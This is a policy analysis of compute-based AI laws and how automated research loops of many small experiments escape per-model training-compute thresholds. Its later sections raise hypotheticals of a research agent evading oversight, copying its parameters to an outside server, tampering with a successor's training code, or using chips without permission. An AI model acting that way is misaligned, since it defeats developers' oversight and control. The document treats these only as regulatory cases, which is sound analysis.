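# Compute-based AI rules and the many small experiments of automated research

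## How AI models are developed and how computation is counted

Compute-based AI rules are laws that apply to an AI model once its developer has used more than a fixed amount of computation to train it. This amount is called a training-compute threshold, and it applies to each model separately. In the European Union, the threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack (European Commission, 2025).

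Besides the final training run, developers use compute to run experiments, generate text to train on and train models that they never release. Together, these uses and the final training run make up their R&D compute. Developers also run finished models in-house as coding and research assistants, which is called internal inference. AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own with tools such as a code editor, now do part of the research, including choosing and running experiments.

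### Counting computation

Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares total computation to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

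Engineers usually record computing use in GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Chips differ a lot in speed, so people often convert these figures into hours on one reference chip, the Nvidia H100. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, they multiply by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, which is the share of that peak a job actually achieves.

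FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older chip, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Real training jobs never sustain the peak rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. A worked example from the European Commission therefore assumes 50% utilisation. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 370,000 H100-hours then come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour.

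The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, an American company, trained a full-size language model named Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Each chip had a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, and average utilisation was 18%, so the formula gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too high, because only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the finished model. Failures, restarts and other uses of the cluster took up the rest. Correcting for this gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

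Training computation can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are about the length of a short word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. So FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within about a tenth of the hardware-based estimate. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates. Running a finished model, called inference, takes only the two operations per parameter used for prediction.

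Utilisation varies a lot even within one project, so GPU-hours can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate. When Reflection AI went on to train Beam on much longer texts, utilisation fell from a steady 21% to 13.7% and then to 7.7%.

### From a small test to a finished model

Developers cannot work out by reasoning alone which design will train best, so they begin with small tests. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built its three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, gives the example of training on scientific papers. This can make a small model worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text, because they are so specialised and narrow in style. The team's rule was to change the recipe only after a test had shown that the change helped. In each test, which engineers call an ablation, they trained a model with only one thing changed,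 such as the mix of data or a part of the architecture, and compared it with the unaltered version.

Hugging Face's usual test trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s a day and a half. That is about 290 GPU-hours and 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 12,000 times less compute than the Beam run above. The team ran more than a hundred tests of various sizes. Experiments elsewhere can be far smaller or far larger. The roughly 450 runs for *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) took an estimated 3,000 GPU-hours in total, or under seven each. For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which studies how minor design choices affect a model's handling of long texts, training 26 models took about 170,000 H100-hours, or 6,500 each.

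Results from a small model do not always hold for a large one. In Hugging Face's experience, a developer can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps needs a longer test on something closer to the final model before the developer relies on it. When the final model is too large for such tests, developers use a smaller substitute. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (32 billion of them active for any one token), ran some of their tests on a version with three billion parameters, half a billion of them active.

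The other answer is to repeat a promising test at several sizes. Reflection AI built a ladder of models from 300 million to 6 billion active parameters and gave every rung the same number of tokens per parameter. Under that rule a model ten times smaller costs about a hundred times less to train, since parameters and tokens shrink together. The team first trained the unchanged recipe on every rung and fitted a curve to the results:

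L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here L is the loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not seen; C is the training FLOP; and a, b and c are fitted constants, with b negative so that the loss falls as computation grows. Reflection then trained models with the modified recipe and used the curve to estimate how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The compute efficiency of the change is that estimate divided by the computation the modified recipe used. If a modified model needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss that the old recipe reaches with 1.2 × 10²¹, the ratio is 1.2, and later runs get the same gain if it holds at full size. Reflection treated differences under 5% as noise and adopted a change only if the gain appeared reliably across the rungs and the change did not harm stability or test scores.

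Changes that help individually can interfere with each other, so Reflection's engineers occasionally combined many proposals and trained a model with all of them at the next-largest model size. If the result matched the curve, the combined version became the new baseline. Shortly before launching the full run, they also tested the final software and settings at reduced scale and compared loss, speed and memory use with their estimates. Unexpected problems can still appear at full scale, and one forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens.

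Part of the text used to train models now comes from other models. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call such synthetic data a standard component of training large language models. They studied rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web text, and generated over a trillion tokens to compare prompts, generator models and source texts. Generating this text is inference, and a model with one billion parameters would use around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, excluding the computation needed to read the originals.

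The final training run then produces the model for release. Its first part, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge from trillions of tokens of general text; the Beam figures above are for this part. Reflection AI followed it with a shorter midtraining on selected science, code and long documents, after which Beam could take in a million tokens at once. Post-training makes the model useful to people. In fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate good example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Reflection also trained separate specialist models for agent work and for safety, and used them as teachers for the final model.

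Post-training used to require little computation compared with pretraining. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining computation, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of. Beam's main reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts. The run took about seven million GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining. The ratio in FLOP may well be lower, because about 80% of those chips were generating attempts, and chips that generate text tend to run further below their peak performance.

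### Why laws count training computation

Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most powerful models had several reasons to measure training computation. It roughly tracks capability, because a model's error falls steadily as training computation grows, and models with lower error can usually do more, including harmful things. Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a developer who cuts computation to stay under the limit will generally end up with a weaker model. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. The European Commission also points out that computation combines model size and amount of data into one number, so one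 limit is enough.

Hardly anyone defends training computation as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look, partly because better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improved algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. A major purpose of experiments is to find such improvements, but the same article explains that estimates of a model's training computation conventionally cover the final pretraining run and leave out the test runs before it.

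### Automated research loops

The daily work of AI research is fairly repetitive. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and policy experts, divides it into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, plus studying other people's work and communicating. In an automated research loop, AI agents propose, run and analyse the experiments, using each result to choose the next one.

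The simplest public version is *karpathy/autoresearch*, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A person gives an agent a small but real training program for a language model and leaves it to work overnight. The agent edits the code, perhaps changing the model's architecture, and trains the model for five minutes. It then measures the model's prediction error on text kept out of the training data. It keeps the change and builds on it if the error has fallen, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. The setup needs a single GPU and, according to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, three files. Eight hours allow at most 96 runs, each of which would use about 10¹⁷ FLOP on an H100 at 40% utilisation.

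A loop like this uses computing to run both the experiments and the agents. Whenever an agent reads code, plans a change or interprets a log, a finished model is running, and inside an AI company that is internal inference. Often the public cannot use that model yet, since companies use new models for their own research before release, as Toner and colleagues report.

Whether the agent or its experiments use more computation depends on the set-up. If the agent in Karpathy's loop were a model like Beam and processed 100,000 tokens per experiment, it would use about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is a small fraction of what the five-minute training run uses. A larger model that reasons at length about a tiny experiment could easily use more computation than the experiment itself.

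This raises three questions for regulators. Do existing rules cover this computing, given that each experiment is so small and the agents' own work may not train a model? How much of it is there compared with the final training runs? And how could regulators track it, whether through company reports, accounts of everything the companies' chips do, or checks on the chips themselves?

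## What the model thresholds count and leave out

The compute thresholds in the laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois apply to one model at a time, so a developer's experiments matter under these laws only if they count towards training a particular model. The EU has the most detailed rules on what counts, and it deliberately excludes most experiments.

### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act gives no number for deciding which models are general-purpose, so the European Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn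 text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much. The criterion is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if training took 10²⁴ FLOP, but they do cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³.

The Act itself sets the threshold for the stricter duties on models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest this presumption with evidence such as benchmark scores, but the European Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made the model harmless. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if that model is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable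 impact.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that they will cross it. Since they reserve chips for a large run well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. They give the estimate to two significant figures in the notification and explain their method.

Experiments can fall outside these rules because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. But the Commission considers that a company can place a model on the market by using it in internal processes essential to a service it sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

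The duties for models with systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle. In the Commission's view, the lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experimental runs. It includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

These figures appear to be unchanged. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to either threshold and gives 10²³ as the current criterion. It dates the guidelines to 2026, whereas the Commission's download page still offered only the July 2025 text in May 2026. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August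 2026. Its AI Office plans to rely mainly on technical talks with companies and to use formal powers if those talks fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### What counts towards 10²⁵

An annex to the guidelines explains how to add up the computation for each threshold. For the 10²³ criterion, developers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is that they should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The European Commission derives this rule from a recital to the Act, one of the introductory passages that explain its purpose. The recital refers to activities intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

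Developers who train on synthetic text that is not publicly accessible must count the computation used to generate the text, including any text they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Developers who merge several models, or start training from the parameters of an existing one, must also count the computation that went into those parameters.

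The Commission also lists computation that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- training the "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
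- repeating calculations to save memory
- computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans"

The last item covers most experiments. The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards.

Such details can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Pretraining took Reflection AI's Beam to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under half of 10²⁵. Its reinforcement-learning run then used seven million GPU-hours, with most of the chips generating attempts. The guidelines don't mention such attempts by name, but the attempts closely resemble private synthetic data. If they count, an average utilisation of just over 11% in that run would take Beam past 10²⁵. If only the parameter updates count, Beam probably stays below. The specialist models that Reflection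 trained as teachers would not count in either case.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. Still, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It accepts that the list of exclusions may change as the technology evolves.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set a threshold ten times higher and have a much shorter counting rule. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as foundation models whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for general use. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the law by moving part of the work to whole-number arithmetic.

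The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, although neither stage reaches 10²⁶. The law covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to use that much compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

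The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same definition and counting rule almost word for word. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version also required that the computing for a model cost more than $100 million, but lawmakers dropped that test to match California. New York exempts academic AI research at its accredited universities.

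The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold and counting rule in its engrossed version, the text that one chamber passed and sent to the other. Its definition of a developer, however, doesn't mention computing that the developer only intends to use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept the 10²⁶ threshold. The New York and Illinois laws will both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois bill delays the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor until 2028.

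None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data, distillation or experiments. The counting rule lists what the total "shall include", so it doesn't strictly rule out adding other computing. But everything on the list is work on the model itself or on the model the developer built it from. An experiment that yields only a finding trains a different model, so on the most natural reading the states leave it out, as the EU does.

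### Twenty thousand small experiments

Suppose a company runs 20,000 experiments in a year and each one trains a small language model with 10²² FLOP, enough to train 1.3 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so each experiment takes about 8,000 GPU-hours. That is a bit more than the average run in *Cracks in the Foundation*, so it is large for an experiment but not extraordinary. Together the experiments use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and take 160 million GPU-hours. That would keep about 18,000 chips running all year and cost roughly $320 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

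| Rule | Threshold for one model | One experiment | All 20,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | one tenth of the threshold | 2,000 times the threshold |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | one thousandth | 20 times |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP | one ten-thousandth | 2 times |

No single experiment comes close to any of the thresholds. The Commission's examples of models outside its rules include a language model trained with 10²² FLOP that cannot do a wide range of tasks competently. An earlier draft set the general-purpose criterion at 10²² FLOP, which would have put these experiments at the threshold. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the Commission raised the criterion tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP. The Commission had noticed that its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profit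 groups, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

Whether the total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts towards anything depends on what the company gets out of the experiments.

Sometimes an experimental model becomes part of the final one. If a company merges the parameters of 50 experimental models into its final model, the EU rule adds the compute used to train all 50, which is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The state laws probably also count an experimental model if the company continues training it. Whether rejected models count is less clear. Suppose the company trains 100 candidates and continues with the best one. By analogy with the 100 text samples, all 100 runs should count, because the company needed them to find the best one. But the Commission applied that reasoning only to data, and the company could plausibly describe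 the other 99 runs as exploratory research.

If the experiments produce training data, the EU rule is clearer, though its results are a little odd. Suppose the company had used the computation for 2,000 of the experiments to generate text. If it keeps the text private and trains its final model on it, generating the text alone adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the model's total, twice the threshold. The company doesn't have to count this computation if it makes the text public, or if the project fails and it discards everything, although rejected samples from a successful project do count. Under the state laws, the company could argue that generating text isn't training.

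Most experiments, like Hugging Face's tests of different data mixes, only show the developer what works. If all 20,000 are like this and people study the results, the experiments add nothing to the compute total under any of the four laws. The company could then train its final model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold, even though it used about 22 times as much compute to work out how to train it.

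Automated research makes the EU exclusion harder to apply. The Commission exempts computation that helps a model only through lessons learnt by humans, but in an automated research loop, perhaps no human learns them. Taken literally, the exemption does not cover such experiments, and the general rule would count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The 20,000 experiments would then put any model they improved above 10²⁵ FLOP, however small its final training run.

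There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The Commission probably wanted to separate findings from data and parameters, and may not have been thinking about who does the learning. It also starts the lifecycle only at the large pretraining run. Its list gives only examples, so similar computing could be exempt without being listed. But the general rule is broad, and a company that hands its experiments over to agents can't be sure that the exemption still applies. Whether it does would matter most for models whose own training stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, since the full set of duties already applies above that.

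The agents' own computing, or internal inference, is tiny in this example. If an agent the size of Beam processed ten million tokens per experiment, it would use about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per experiment and 9 × 10²¹ for all 20,000, which is less than a single experiment uses. Running a finished model does not train it, so this computing normally counts towards no threshold. The EU makes an exception when the agent's output becomes private training data, so the computing an agent uses to write example solutions for the next model to imitate counts towards that model's total. Computing used to fix bugs in the training code normally does not count, unless the literal reading of the human-lessons exemption is correct.

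### Is training computation still a good measure?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training computation is becoming a worse guide to risk. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months, as in the research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, after three years a developer can get the same performance with a sixteenth of the computation. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier. A fixed threshold would therefore leave out increasingly capable models. Distillation makes this worse, because a small model can learn from a large one whose training computation isn't counted toward the small model's total.

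Experiments are one source of these improvements. Suppose the 20,000 experiments turn up ten changes to the training recipe, each making training 1.2 times as compute-efficient. If the gains multiply, efficiency improves about sixfold, so a final run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that needed 5.6 × 10²⁵ with the old recipe. Heim and Koessler argue that cutting computation to stay under the limit generally means a weaker model. This is true for a fixed recipe, but less so if the developer can move computing from the final run into experiments that improve the recipe.

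A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models currently exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will probably be far behind the best ones of their day.

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though it considers a criterion that includes compute the most suitable approach at present. Heim and Koessler propose using thresholds only as a first filter, which means regulators also need other tools. In the EU, developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, change the threshold or add benchmarks. The underlying legal standard also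 changes over time, because it is relative to the most advanced models at the time.

The states have fewer options because their definitions include no way to designate a capable model that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but the legislature would have to make any change. The federal government has avoided setting a number. Crowell & Moring describe an executive order that creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training computation a covered model needs.

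There are also practical reasons to leave experiments out. One experiment's finding may improve every model a company trains for years, so a per-model rule would have to divide the experiment's compute among those models or count it several times. Developers would also find it harder to estimate a model's total compute before training starts. A model trained with 10²² FLOP is also unlikely to be very dangerous in itself.

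This defence is pretty convincing for dangers that come from people misusing or stealing a powerful model. A regulator worried about those can ignore the small experiments as long as someone checks what the final model can do. The defence is much weaker if the worry is how quickly a company is improving its models. The EU's power of designation doesn't help much there, since the Commission can use it only on a model comparable to the most advanced ones, and none of the 20,000 experimental models would qualify. If people learn the lessons from the experiments, the company could run twice as many next year without having to notify anyone under these thresholds.

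## Rules that reach the developer, its computing clusters or its internal use of models

A company that runs 20,000 small experiments can stay below every model threshold. A law could still cover it by applying to any company that spends enough on AI, or by requiring companies to report how they use their own models or what chips they own. American lawmakers and officials have tried or proposed versions of all three approaches since 2023.

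### The FRONTIER Act's spending tests

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of frontier AI. It would divide developers into three tiers, and each higher tier would add duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Largest model | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
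| Frontier developer | above 10²⁶ operations, finished or in training | no test | no test |
| Large | same | above $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large | same | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The spending test covers "AI-related development expenditures," meaning whatever a company spends on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however it accounts for the money. Experiments count, including failed ones on tiny models. Researchers' salaries and the cost of running research agents probably count too, though the bill mentions neither. The test adds up the spending of all affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by dividing its costs among subsidiaries.

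But the spending test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. The company with 20,000 experiments a year spends about $320 million a year on computing, or $960 million over 36 months. A hundred researchers at $500,000 a year each would add $150 million over the same period and take the total past $1 billion. If the company's largest model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, though, it is not a frontier developer, however much it spends on experiments, and it would have no duties under the bill. Nor would a laboratory that spent $10 billion on experiments and sold the resulting methods to other companies.

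Without this gate, a company that develops driving software for cars might have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, because the bill's definition of spending covers every kind of AI. Today's leading developers have passed the gate permanently, since a company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier developer. The gap mostly concerns newcomers and companies whose experiments have taught them to train good models with less computing. Officials couldn't close this gap, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them.

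The revenue test leaves a second gap. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each model it released, but it wouldn't have to give the government any assessments of how it uses its models internally.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) listed no action beyond its referral to two House committees. If passed, the bill would displace much of the state legislation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a clause aimed at laws such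 as those of California, New York and Illinois.

### The case for regulating companies

A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office praised the bill for tying coverage to investment in AI research, which spares smaller companies the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They want the law to apply to large AI developers as companies and to depend less on the properties of individual models.

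Another doubt about training computation as a measure, besides the usual ones, is that it leaves out the computation a model does when it is used. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a Californian bill of that year. It had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so it owed much of its ability to computation at the time of use.

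Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the counting rules to get harder to write, and one of their examples is automated research. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then trains a new model with it using too little computation to cross the threshold. Should the new model be covered because a covered model helped design it? Would the answer change if people did much of the work? What if the new model goes on to invent a third design? They think these questions can be answered, but object that under a law with a model threshold, they have to be answered before anyone knows whether the law applies, and different states may answer them differently.

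A company threshold avoids the problem because it applies regardless of which model an experiment improved. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. With the same hundred researchers, the company in the example would be covered if it ran about 60,000 experiments a year instead of 20,000, even if it never used more than 10²² FLOP to train a model.

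Their other main argument is that some risks arise from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developer intended, to build new models or monitor the company's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and American regulators therefore supervise many financial firms as institutions. But it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time, because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. An automated research loop looks more like a bank. Any danger would come from thousands of runs and the agents that choose them, so regulators could easily examine every experimental model and miss it.

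Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. Companies might split their spending among several legal entities, but courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. The more worrying objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend too little to be covered. They concede that company-based rules might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest.

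The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, instead wants a federal agency to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, and to keep updating the definition. This would handle capable models trained with little compute better than a fixed FLOP threshold. But it would still leave out small experimental models, which have no dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties.

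Spending is an imperfect measure too. As chips get cheaper, a company can run the same experiments for less, so a rule with a fixed dollar threshold will slowly cover less research. A spending total also doesn't distinguish a company that spends $1 billion on a single large training run from one that spends it on 60,000 experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers would have to revise the dollar threshold, though less often than a model threshold.

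I think they make a strong case about which companies a law should cover, but they deliberately leave open what those companies should have to report. The FRONTIER Act follows a compromise they discuss, which covers a company only if it both trains a large model and spends a certain amount. They call hybrids of this general kind a sensible intermediate step, but warn that they keep some of the drawbacks of a model threshold. The compromise would leave out a company that only runs experiments, just as a model threshold would.

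### Risk summaries for internal use

Once a company is covered, the most promising way to regulate its experiments is through the agents that run them. The experimental models are small, but the agent is often one of the company's best models, and several rules apply to how a developer uses such a model in-house.

California's SB 53 requires developers above the revenue threshold to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The FRONTIER Act has closely similar requirements for its large and very large tiers, but the summaries go to the Under Secretary of Commerce.

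The summaries are about catastrophic risk, which both texts define narrowly. In the FRONTIER Act it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things, none of which is speeding up AI research: help someone develop or release a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

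Suppose a covered developer lets its best model run 20,000 experiments in a quarter. The company might explain in its summary that it had considered whether the agent could copy its own parameters to an outside server or tamper with its successor's training code, and judged both unlikely because people review the code and the agent has no internet access. This would help a regulator understand that the company is automating research and roughly what stops it from going wrong. But the company could leave out how many experiments the agent ran, how much computing they used, how often a person checked the results and whether the next model will be ready six months early. A more forthcoming company might include all of this, since an assessment of control is hard to follow without it. The regulator would still struggle to compare companies, because each could choose its own measures.

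The FRONTIER Act goes further than California in who can check the summary. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own risk framework, which must cover decisions about using a model internally. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate, and this expressly includes internal use. The organisation could ask for the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and would report to the government at least every six months. It could ask for a loop's experiment logs if it thought they bore on catastrophic risk. This seems the most likely channel in these laws and bills to give an outsider a detailed view of automated research, but it exists only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion in 36 months.

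The bill's public register would add little. Large developers would have to file their names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but no figures for spending or computing. Readers could infer little more than that a listed company had spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a company's development or internal use of a frontier model if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Such an order could stop a company from using the model as a research agent, but it couldn't stop the experiments themselves. The company could continue them with human researchers or with an agent below the 10²⁶ threshold.

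### Incident reports and the ability to automate research

A regulator would learn about a loop from incident reports only when something has gone wrong, and the laws differ in what counts. Under SB 53, a developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to get around its monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops the death or injury condition and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, the same as New York's. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use.

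A research agent might find a way onto chips it has no permission to use and run a thousand extra experiments there. If nobody is hurt, this is not a reportable loss of control in California, and the company would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way. Under the FRONTIER Act it might be a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define the term. If the agent had permission to run the same experiments, the company would have nothing to report under either text, however much the experiments improved its next model.

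The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to addressing automated research itself. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June 2026. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, mentioned AI systems "accelerating their own development" as one reason the government needs to know when something goes wrong. The bill had no co-sponsors in July and was with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* page (2026).

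The bill has no FLOP threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, giving particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable. Developers would have to report each of these within seven days. The unauthorised use of chips in the example would probably qualify, because reportable behaviour includes signs that a model is trying to gain unauthorised access to systems. Developers would also have to report evidence that a model has shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development or improvement of advanced AI, so the success of a research loop might itself require a report.

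This provision applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety, and the model has shown the ability "when unprompted". Research agents normally act on instructions, even if the instruction is only to improve a training program overnight. A strict reading would therefore cover an agent that started improving AI systems without being asked, but not any loop that a company sets up on purpose. On a looser reading, "unprompted" might mean that nobody guided the agent step by step, and a loop such as Karpathy's would then meet that condition. The bill doesn't define the word, so the Secretary's guidelines could determine much of what the provision covers.

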